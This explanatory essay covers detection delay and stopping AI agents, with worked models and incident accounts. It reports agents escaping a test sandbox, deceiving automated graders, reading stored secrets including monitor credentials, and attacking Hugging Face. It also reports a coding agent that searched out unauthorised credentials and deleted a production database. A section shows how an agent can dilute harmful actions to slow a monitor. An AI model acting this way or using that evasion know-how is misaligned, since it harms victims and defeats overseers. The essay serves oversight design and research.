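# Detection delay, machine-speed harm and effects that outlast an AI shutdown

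## What it takes to stop an AI system

An AI system has stopped when no part of it is still acting. A chatbot that only returns text is easy to stop, since the user can close the window and ignore the answer. Stopping became harder as companies connected AI models to email accounts, code repositories, payment systems and machinery, where an error can take effect before anyone has read it. Lawmakers have begun to respond. The EU's AI Act requires that people can interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that this vocabulary is misleading, because a switch is equipment, whereas stopping is something institutions do, and it requires someone with the evidence and authority to use the switch.

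Stopping an AI system also takes time, and the system keeps acting in the meantime. Similarly, a car keeps moving while the driver reacts and then while the brakes work. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h, a motorway speed), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 × 1.5 = 45 metres before braking. If the brakes then slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, which is roughly what good tyres manage on a dry road, the braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 900 / 14, or about 64 metres. The total stopping distance is about 109 metres. Better brakes would shorten the braking distance, but the car would still travel 45 metres before the driver applied them.

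The 1.5 seconds is an average that the Transport Research Laboratory drew from the academic literature, according to *New figures show Highway Code falls short on stopping distances*, by the British road safety charity Brake. The Highway Code, the official British guide for road users, assumes 0.67 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a little over 30 metres per second, the difference adds 25 metres to the stopping distance.

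### The model and the software around it

Most current AI agents are built around a large language model, which takes in text and puts out text. By itself, the model cannot send an email or delete a file. An agent joins the model to software that turns its outputs into actions. This software is usually called a harness, though usage is unsettled and some writers call part of it the "scaffold". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for everything the model needs and does not itself supply, and this broad sense is the useful one for discussing how to stop an agent.

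An agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as running a command or paying an invoice. According to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), the harness executes the call within the permissions the user has granted. It then returns the result to the model, which produces the next call, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something breaks it.

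To do any of this, the agent needs credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate, in May 2026 guidance written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the privileges to use tools and systems among an agent's defining attributes. It also notes that agents prove their identity to other services with secret keys or tokens. These powers belong to the software around the model, not to the text the model produces.

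An operator can stop an AI system through its harness. If the harness stops sending the model input, the loop ends. If it refuses every tool call, the model can still produce text but can't act on it. If the operator revokes the keys, outside services reject the calls. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists stopping conditions among the things a harness controls, along with the tools the model may call. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a harness can also contain approval checkpoints, where an action waits until a person consents to it. None of these measures requires changing the model or getting its cooperation.

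Stopping an agent is different from stopping a model. An operator who halts one harness leaves the same model running in every other product built on it. A provider who withdraws a model cuts off all its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

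The harness is a good place to halt an agent only as long as the agent's actions go through it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some agents can start further agents, and that tools may operate outside the boundary that the operator monitors. An agent may also escape its confinement, as OpenAI's agents did during a test in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

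### Four stages

Four stages lie between an agent's first harmful action and its last.

- Detection: someone, or a monitor (a program that watches what the agent does), notices that something is wrong. The time from the first harmful action to this moment is the detection latency.
- Diagnosis: people find out what is happening, which system is causing it and whether the alarm is real.
- Decision: somebody with the authority to do so orders a stop.
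- Actuation: operators or their software carry out the order, until no part of the system is still acting.

The time to stop is the whole interval:

time to stop = detection latency + diagnosis + decision + actuation

This division into stages has precedents. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the work that machines can take over from human operators into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action, to help designers choose how far to automate each function. The same choice arises for each stage of a stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the sequence as detect, understand, decide, intervene. They add that the stages can overlap and that an intervention need not wait for a full explanation. The time to stop can therefore be shorter than the sum of the stages. An operator who halts first and investigates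 afterwards removes diagnosis from the time to stop, but will sometimes halt a system that was doing nothing wrong. An automatic stop also removes the wait for a person, because a preset condition triggers it. Emergency braking in newer cars works this way, acting on a sensor reading before the driver has moved.

Time to stop starts at the first harmful action, whether or not anybody was watching. Measures of a driver's reaction start later. Oxfordshire County Council's advice to drivers defines thinking distance as what the car covers between the driver realising that they need to brake and applying the brakes. The Transport Research Laboratory's 1.5 seconds starts earlier than that, since it includes perceiving and recognising the emergency. A driver at 30 metres per second who spends two seconds looking at a phone adds 60 metres to the 109, nearly as much as the whole braking distance.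 Similarly, an operator who reports having halted an agent five minutes after the alert has left out the detection latency. For software, that may be the largest part of the time to stop because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners observe, the processes of an agentic system can outpace human monitoring.

A stop button normally shortens only actuation. Perez gives an example from outside AI. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes, although a marked stop button was right there. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Pressing the button would have taken a moment, so the delay was in people recognising the emergency and deciding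 to act.

Stop buttons still matter. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. He found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases he analyzed. Where a stop had been possible and did not happen, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, in many cases because nobody had clear authority to step in. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical means. These shares are rough, because language models did the classifying and the database includes only reported cases. They do suggest that the technical means to stop an agent are often missing, in which case a working button would be a real improvement.

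A halted system can also be dangerous, which complicates actuation. A car that brakes to a standstill in the fast lane at night is a hazard. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a machine or process can stay without causing harm. For the car, that means being stopped on the hard shoulder, and getting there takes longer than braking in the lane.

### Stopping in time

Time to harm is the time from the first harmful action to the point at which the damage to be prevented has been done. A stop prevents that damage only if

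time to stop < time to harm

The time to harm depends on which damage is being considered. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database with a single command, the time to harm is close to zero, and no procedure that begins with detection can be quick enough. If an agent drains an account through thousands of small transfers, it may take hours to move most of the money.

For the car, it is better to compare distances than times. The car in the example needs 1.5 seconds to react and about 4.3 to brake, 5.8 in all. An obstacle 120 metres ahead is only 4 seconds away at full speed, so the simple inequality implies a crash. In fact the car stops 11 metres short of the obstacle, because it slows down as it brakes. The simple inequality holds for a system that keeps acting at its full rate until it halts. If operators can slow a system first, by capping its transactions or withdrawing some of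 its permissions, they may prevent the damage even if a complete halt takes longer than the system would need to cause that damage at its full rate.

A stop can fail by arriving late, the case the inequality describes, or by leaving residual effects, which are changes the system made in the world that remain after it has halted. Residual effects can occur even when the stop is on time. For example, a driver who stops well short of a pedestrian may already have dented a parked car.

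Residual effects in software are easy to overlook because halting the agent can seem to solve the problem. A 2026 commentary in Gulf News gives two examples. If an agent has sent a payment instruction to another system, stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, and the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. If an agent has been altering customer records, halting it prevents further changes but does not correct the earlier ones. An operator who counts the payment system as part of what must stop will treat a pending payment as unfinished actuation, while one who counts only the agent will consider the stop complete and the payment a residual effect. The two operators could therefore report very different times to stop for the same event.

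Some effects that outlast a shutdown are easier to deal with than others. An action is irreversible if no later action can undo it, or can undo it only with prohibitive effort or expense. It may still be possible to take a compensating action, which offsets the earlier one without erasing it, such as issuing a refund or a correction notice. Paying for a dented car is a compensating action, but nothing compensates for a death in the same sense. In finance, the law sets a point, called settlement finality, after which nobody can revoke a payment or transfer, so a payment that was reversible in the morning may be irreversible by the afternoon.

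Delayed-onset harm appears or becomes visible long after the action that caused it, so it combines late detection with effects that outlast a shutdown. Detection may take months or years. By the time anyone orders a stop, the system may have been out of use for a long time, leaving only its lasting effects to deal with.

### Is a late stop worth anything?

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses an objection to the common promise that a developer will take down an AI agent on confirming that it is scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not give it). The objection is that a late stop is useless, because detection and take-down take time and the agent's code can reach a product in the meantime. The paper largely accepts this and proposes an earlier control, which is to review the agent's code before it goes anywhere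 that matters. For problems that come to light later, it adds a quarantine, in which the developers trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean state, pull it from every build and check it again.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (x-risk is short for existential risk) makes the point with driving, where even perfect brakes are not enough if the driver has no time to react. Its argument is about whole societies, in which events might speed up until people no longer have time to notice problems and choose a response. A counterargument given there, which also applies to single agents, is that AI will probably speed up both the detection of dangers and the response to them. That is plausible for detection, where a program can do the watching, but it helps less where people have to diagnose the problem and decide what to do.

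Sienicki and Sienicki write that once an AI system's effects have spread into other systems, stopping it may still prevent further damage while leaving the earlier consequences intact.

The car example supports both sides. A car travelling at 30 metres per second hits an obstacle 40 metres ahead at full speed, because the obstacle is inside the reaction distance. If the obstacle is 80 metres ahead, the car brakes for 35 metres and hits it at about 20 metres per second, with less than half its original energy. That is still a terrible collision, but less severe than it would have been without brakes. Anyone standing 110 metres or more down the road is not hit. The two sides therefore disagree mostly because they have different kinds of harm in mind. Stopping an agent after it has deleted a database saves none of the database, but stopping one that has sent 300 of 1,000 fraudulent emails spares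 the other 700 people.

Sceptics are also right that an operator who trusts their ability to stop an agent may give it powers it would never otherwise have received, including some that can do all their damage on first use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators be able to interrupt a task while it runs and reverse its effects afterwards. For high-impact actions, they also recommend that a person approve the action before the agent takes it, and that the designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

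## How damage grows with each second of delay

An operator who halts an agent halfway through its work may save half of what was at risk, nearly all of it, or nothing. It depends on how the damage builds up. Let h(t) be the harm rate, meaning the damage per second, at t seconds after the first harmful action. The damage by the time of the stop, T, is the sum of the harm rate over all the time up to T, which is an integral:

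H(T) = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

The value of the stop is the share of the total harm that it averts:

value of the stop = 1 − H(T) / H(total)

Here H(total) is the damage the system would have done if nobody had stopped it. For the agent halted after 300 of its 1,000 fraudulent emails, the value is 1 − 300/1,000, or 0.7.

Each extra second of delay adds harm at whatever the rate is at that moment, so the same improvement in reaction time can prevent a great deal of harm in one case and none in another. The formula assumes that harm ends when the system halts, which is false if residual effects continue to do damage. Also, nobody observes H(total) when a stop succeeds, so the formula's result always depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened.

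### A steady rate: Knight Capital

When harm accrues at a steady rate, each second of delay adds the same amount of damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a deletion allegedly carried out by Claude Code, a coding agent, at an average of about 466 files a second. If the agent worked at a steady rate, a user who stopped it after 30 seconds would have saved about 34,000 files.

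A much costlier and better documented case comes from share trading in 2012 and involved no AI. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight had written new code for the program that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function.

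On the morning of 1 August 2012, the eighth server therefore began sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold short (sold without owning) a net $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost over $460 million.

Knight's $460 million loss over 45 minutes averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The rate was not constant, because Knight's own trades moved prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than ten percent. A trader who pushes the price up while buying pays more for each further share, so the loss probably grew faster than the number of trades. A simple way to model this is to assume that the loss grows with the square of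 the elapsed time.

| Stop after | Loss at an even rate | Saved | Loss if it grew with the square of time | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million | $0.2 million | $460 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million | $6 million | $454 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million | $51 million | $409 million |

Each column is based on an assumption because the order gives no minute-by-minute losses. Under either assumption, a stop after 15 minutes would have prevented at least two thirds of the loss.

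Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading, and one attempt made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so further customer orders triggered the old, faulty function on those servers too. If the eight servers shared the incoming orders equally, the proportion reaching the faulty function rose from one in eight to all of them. The rate of harm therefore depended partly on what the responders did, though the SEC's order does not give the time of this attempt, so its share of the loss is unknown. Halting first would have lost Knight some legitimate business but avoided the failed repair. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it misbehaved, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

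The value of Knight's own stop, at 45 minutes, depends on what would have happened without it. At the average rate of loss, a full US trading day of six and a half hours would have cost about $4 billion, and by that measure the stop averted 88 percent of the loss. But Knight would probably have run out of money, or of trading partners, long before the close. Measured against the $460 million Knight actually lost, the stop averted nothing. Any estimate of a stop's value therefore has to specify the total used for comparison.

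### Exponential growth: the Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself between machines without human help. Each copy makes more copies, so the rate of harm grows with the damage already done. The same would be true of an AI agent that starts other agents, each able to start more.

The Slammer worm spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. Slammer fitted into a single packet of data and sent itself to random internet addresses without waiting for a reply, so it spread as fast as each machine's connection allowed. Within ten minutes it had infected at least 75,000 machines, more than 90 percent of those vulnerable.

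Growth like this cannot continue, because the worm runs out of targets. As more machines catch it, more of its attempts land on machines that already have it. The same researchers' later article, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), describes the result as a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. With N vulnerable machines, one infected at the start, and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the number infected after t seconds is

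I(t) = N / (1 + (N − 1) × 2^(−t/8.5))

For N = 75,000, suppose that somebody could halt every copy of the worm at the same moment.

| Stop after | Machines infected | Share spared | Further machines spared by stopping 10 seconds sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 133 | 99.8% | 74 |
| 90 seconds | 1,509 | 98% | 834 |
| 120 seconds | 14,370 | 81% | 7,250 |
| 150 seconds | 54,930 | 27% | 13,850 |
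| 180 seconds | 72,700 | 3% | 2,700 |
| 240 seconds | 74,980 | 0.02% | 22 |

During the first two minutes or so, stopping the worm ten seconds sooner cuts the damage by roughly half or more. Those ten seconds spare the most machines at about 138 seconds, when the worm has reached half of its targets. At four minutes, stopping ten seconds sooner spares 22 machines out of 75,000.

These figures are approximate. The real worm slowed down after about three minutes because it was clogging the networks it needed, so the late rows are too pessimistic. The early rows may be too optimistic. Moore and colleagues derived the 8.5-second doubling time from an estimate that each infected machine compromised about seven others a minute, or roughly one every 8.5 seconds. If new copies start spreading immediately, that rate doubles the total about every 6 seconds.

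Nobody came close to responding within four minutes. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which the researchers call a quick response, but nearly every vulnerable machine was infected long before the earliest blocking started. Even if those sites had reacted in half an hour, they would have prevented almost no infections.

The blocking did reduce a different harm. Slammer carried no destructive code, and most of the disruption, including cancelled flights and failed cash machines, came from the flood of traffic that infected machines sent out. Like Knight's trades, this traffic did harm for as long as it continued. If it would otherwise have gone on at the same level for twelve hours, blocking it after one hour prevented eleven twelfths of it. Stopping a system may therefore reduce one harm even when it does nothing to reduce another.

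Whether people can respond at all depends on how quickly the damage doubles. The Code Red worm, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. Starting from one machine, it would have needed about eleven hours to reach half of them. An hour's delay during that growth roughly triples the damage, but a team of engineers can do useful work in an hour. Staniford, Moore, Paxson and Weaver simulated a worm that carries a list of vulnerable machines and so wastes no time searching. According to the abstract of their 2004 paper, quoted in *The math behind Flash Worms*, it could reach 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. That is shorter than an attentive driver's reaction time, so in practice people could not intervene while it spread.

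### One irreversible act: the PocketOS database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, published the next day, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed. It searched for others and, in an unrelated file, found a key that Crane had created for managing web addresses. It used the key to send one command to Railway, the company hosting the data, to delete a storage volume that it took to be part of the test environment. The volume held both the live database and the backups that Crane relied on, and the deletion took nine seconds.

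For an act like this, the harm rate is zero except for a moment when it is enormous. H(T) is the whole loss for any T that a person could achieve, so stopping the agent prevents none of it. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which is quick by most standards but more than sixty times as long as the deletion took. Neither halving that delay nor giving the agent a better stop button would have reduced the loss, because the agent had already finished.

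When Crane wrote, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup he could use was three months old. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster and has since recovered the database. This is the vendor's account, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

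The deletion turned out to be reversible, though for two days the company had good reason to think it was not. But Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports a similar deletion in July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one and backups restored only part of the data.

PocketOS's customers suffered a second harm, which did grow with time. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. This harm continued until the data returned, so its size depended on how long recovery took.

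Crane writes that Railway's keys could not be limited to particular operations and that nothing warned him what the agent's key could do. Abdelwahab answers that narrower keys existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating keys did not make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest route produced a key with more access than the work required. On either account, the agent had access that nobody had meant to give it. Limiting the key would have made the deletion command fail.

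### Harm that starts only past a threshold

After the incident, Railway also began holding all deletions for 48 hours before carrying them out. Its website had always done this, but commands sent directly by software, like the agent's, had taken effect at once. An operator can now take a full day to notice a mistaken deletion and still lose nothing.

In the general form, the harm rate stays at zero until some moment D and then rises. Any stop before D has a value of 1, however long after the first harmful action it comes. An operator who cancels the deletion after a minute is no better off than one who cancels it after 47 hours. After D, the harm may take any of the other forms. Railway's deletions, for example, become a single irreversible act once the 48 hours are over, at least for a customer with no other copy.

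Knight Capital also had time to act before the losses began. From about 8:01 that morning, its system was handling some early orders and sending automatic emails that mentioned the order program and an error involving the old function. Knight's staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. The SEC calls them a potential opportunity to find and fix the fault before trading began. Stopping the system at any point in those 89 minutes would have prevented the whole loss. By 9:40, at the average rate, the loss would have reached $100 million. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

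A grace period is therefore useful only if somebody checks during it. If an agent deletes records that a company opens once a month, 48 hours may pass without anybody missing them. The delay also makes customers wait when they really do want to erase something. Two days is a tolerable wait for deleting a database, but a trading firm could not hold every order for that long.

### Where to spend the effort

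Reducing the time to stop helps most reliably when harm accrues steadily, because each second saved prevents the same amount of harm. When harm grows exponentially, the stop has to come before saturation. For the Slammer worm, this would have meant cutting the time from an hour to about two minutes, and cutting it to half an hour would have brought almost no benefit. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw by July 2002, six months before the worm, and a patched machine was immune regardless of what anyone else did.

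For a single irreversible act, the effort has to go into preventing it or giving it a threshold, as Railway did. The threshold sets a deadline, and detection has to happen reliably before it.

One agent can cause all of these kinds of harm, depending on which tool it is using. An agent that edits customer records one at a time does damage steadily, but with permission to delete the whole table it could do all of it at once. An operator therefore can't sensibly promise a single stopping time for the whole agent. Each permission needs its own, and for some permissions no achievable time will be short enough to prevent the harm.

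Prevention can also limit the size of the harm instead of forbidding the action. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

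## How long harmful behaviour goes unnoticed

A monitor can rarely tell from a single action that an agent has begun to do harm, because most harmful actions resemble things the agent also does in honest work. An agent that opens a file outside its own folder may be stealing data or following a reference in its instructions. If the monitor raises an alarm every time, its operators will get so many false alarms that they stop reading them. If it waits for more evidence, the agent carries on in the meantime. Trying to catch a change quickly makes an observer "trigger-happy", according to *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013), a survey of the mathematics, but too much caution lengthens the delay.

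### The shortest possible delay

Factory inspectors face the same problem. They want to know soon after a machine has started turning out bad parts, but they can't halt the line over every flawed one. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proposed simple rules for such cases and showed that no other rule does appreciably better when false alarms are rare. Nobody knows in advance when the change will come, so statisticians measure false alarms by the average time between them, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, and look for the rule with the shortest delay in the worst case. Lorden's result is that

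shortest average delay ≈ ln(A) / K

Here A is the average number of observations between false alarms, ln is the natural logarithm, and K is the average information in each observation once the harmful behaviour has begun. The delay is measured in observations.

To see where K comes from, suppose that an agent doing honest work opens a file outside its folder in 1 percent of its actions, and that an agent stealing data does so in 10 percent. An outside file is then ten times likelier to come from a thief, and it adds ln(10) = 2.30 to the evidence of theft. An ordinary action is slightly likelier to come from an honest agent (99 percent against 90), so it adds ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095. For an agent that is in fact stealing, the average per action is

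K = 0.1 × 2.30 − 0.9 × 0.095 ≈ 0.144

A monitor can come close to Lorden's limit by keeping a running score. It adds each action's evidence to the score, never lets it fall below zero, and raises the alarm when it reaches ln(A). While the agent is honest, the score stays near zero. Once the theft begins, the score rises by 0.144 per action on average, so the delay is about ln(A) / 0.144 actions.

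If the agent acts once a second and its operator accepts one false alarm a day, A is 86,400 and ln(A) is 11.4. The average delay is then 11.4 / 0.144, or about 79 actions, which take 79 seconds. If the operator accepts only one false alarm a year, ln(A) rises to 17.3 and the delay to 120 seconds. Making false alarms 365 times rarer therefore adds only 41 seconds to the average delay.

Large cuts in false alarms add relatively little delay, which helps anyone who runs many agents. A company with 1,000 agents, each with a monitor that raises one false alarm a day, would get 1,000 false alarms daily. To reduce the total to one a day, each monitor may raise only one every 1,000 days, and the delay rises from 79 seconds to about 126. For the same reason, tolerating hundreds of times more false alarms shortens the delay by less than a minute. Operators who want much faster detection need observations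 that carry more information.

An agent can push the other way by spreading its harmful actions among ordinary ones:

| Share of actions on outside files | Information per action (K) | Delay at one false alarm a day | Delay at one a year | Extra outside files opened before the alarm (one false alarm a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.144 | 79 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 4.6 minutes | 7 minutes | 11 |
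| 2% | 0.0039 | 48 minutes | 74 minutes | 29 |

The last column leaves out the 1 percent of outside files that an honest agent would have opened anyway. The most cautious thief takes far longer than the boldest one, but steals four times as many files before it is detected. When the departure from normal behaviour is already small, halving it roughly quadruples the delay, so the agent does about twice as much damage before anyone notices. The only drawback of caution for the agent is the extra time, which matters little if the harm has no deadline.

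A monitoring program that reads every action can detect harmful behaviour quickly even when the agent acts fast. If the agent in the example acted ten times a second, the program would need about 95 actions instead of 79, but it would read them in under ten seconds. A person who reads a log at a fixed pace falls further behind as the agent speeds up.

The formula gives a best-case delay. It assumes that honest and harmful behaviour are both known in advance, and that each observation is independent of the last. A real agent's honest behaviour changes with every new task, and its operator seldom knows which kind of harm to expect. The delay is also an average, so some detections take much longer.

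Some actions, however, almost never occur in honest work. An operator can plant a fake password that no legitimate task uses. If a harmful agent is a million times likelier than an honest one to try it, a single attempt adds ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 to the score, more than the 11.4 that the once-a-day monitor needs. OpenAI writes in its technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face that it is now adding deception-based tripwires. These catch an agent that goes looking for credentials, but do little about one that misuses credentials it already has.

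### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The dates below are in Coordinated Universal Time and come from OpenAI's report and from Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

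| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it | An internal OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access at around this time, and an agent using an improvised message board |
| 26 June | Took control of an internal server that supplied software packages | |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
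| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Took the first of about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Extracted data from a Hugging Face production machine | |
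| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran a command of their own on Hugging Face's systems | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Took the last of the reconstructed actions | Hugging Face had found the intrusion and cut off network access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an AI agent but did not know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
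| 19 July, 12:03 | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

OpenAI's detection delay depends on which action it is measured from. The alert came on 19 July, a little over eight days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face, eleven and a half days after they returned to the internet on 8 July, and nearly eight weeks after their first forbidden access in May.

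The eight-day figure may overstate OpenAI's ability to detect the breach, because the alert of 19 July concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. According to the company, that activity played no part in the chain of events that led to the breach. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might not have found out until Hugging Face traced the source of the attack.

People at OpenAI noticed that something was wrong three times before the attack on Hugging Face began. In late May, a team saw the agents' message board and internet access. In June, responders understood that agents were using the package server to move around the network, but on-call staff treated this as part of a test that could continue. In July, staff treated the takeover as a security hole in one server, closed the hole and reported it to the software's maker. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible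 for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why that mattered. The evaluations restarted, and within about a day the agents were back on the internet.

Strictly speaking, the behaviour had already been detected but not correctly diagnosed. The formula suggests why the early alerts were easy to dismiss. Agents are expected to hack in a test of hacking skills, so a network scan there is only weak evidence of a problem. The same scan from an agent meant to be filling in spreadsheets would have been alarming. This defence is weaker for July, when responders found that agents had given themselves administrator powers over a server that other research depended on. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

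Hugging Face was quicker, taking at most 58 hours to detect the intrusion and cut off access. That is the time from the first theft, early on Saturday 11 July, to the last action in the company's reconstruction of the attack, on Monday afternoon. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security signals, and the correlation between several of them exposed the attack. But 58 hours was still too long, since OpenAI estimates that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on a single machine to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters.

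noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the company's later technical report, which acknowledges that several layers of its security software had detected the attack earlier. Nobody raised the severity of those alerts or connected them while the agents were at work. One would expect this if each layer had its own alarm threshold. A layer that sees little of the attack may never reach its threshold, but evidence from independent layers adds up. Ten independent sensors that each provide the same amount of information would together cut the delay to a tenth. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend lengthened the delay.

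The agents took about 160 actions an hour on average, or fewer than three a minute. noze reports 7,677 actions for 11 July alone, about one every eleven seconds. A person could nearly have read them as they happened, but they were hard to pick out from the rest of the traffic because the agents passed their commands and results through ordinary public websites.

Hugging Face also could not have seen the start of the attack. The roughly 4,900 actions of 9 and 10 July took place on machines belonging to OpenAI and others, before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could see the start but had no monitor that recognised it.

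It took another week to find out who was responsible. On 17 July the two companies were already in contact, but neither knew that they were dealing with the same incident. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because the attackers had used them. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which cites Reuters.

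Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

### Would a better monitor have caught it?

OpenAI now monitors its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, across its training runs and evaluations. Responders have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

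Such monitoring probably helps, because a written plan to trick the scoring system is much stronger evidence of harmful behaviour than a network request, which may be innocent. OpenAI found that its agents reasoned very openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders, and it found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. The delay in July therefore occurred even though the agents made little effort to hide from people.

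The claim is harder to assess because OpenAI ran the test on an incident it already understood, and it says hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. The next incident may look different. A monitor of written reasoning also loses much of its value if models learn to plan harmful actions without writing them down.

The leaders of the US House of Representatives' cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 31 July, concerned that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). When harmful behaviour resembles an agent's ordinary work, real-time detection could reasonably mean detection within minutes or hours, though not at the first harmful action. The mathematics does not account for a delay of eight days. OpenAI already had enough evidence by 5 July that a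 monitor or a person could have raised the alarm before the attack began.

### Three months in the transcripts

Anthropic's case shows even more clearly how long evidence can go unread. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, and on 30 July it announced that its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models had reached the open internet from a test environment run by an outside company, which should have had no internet connection.

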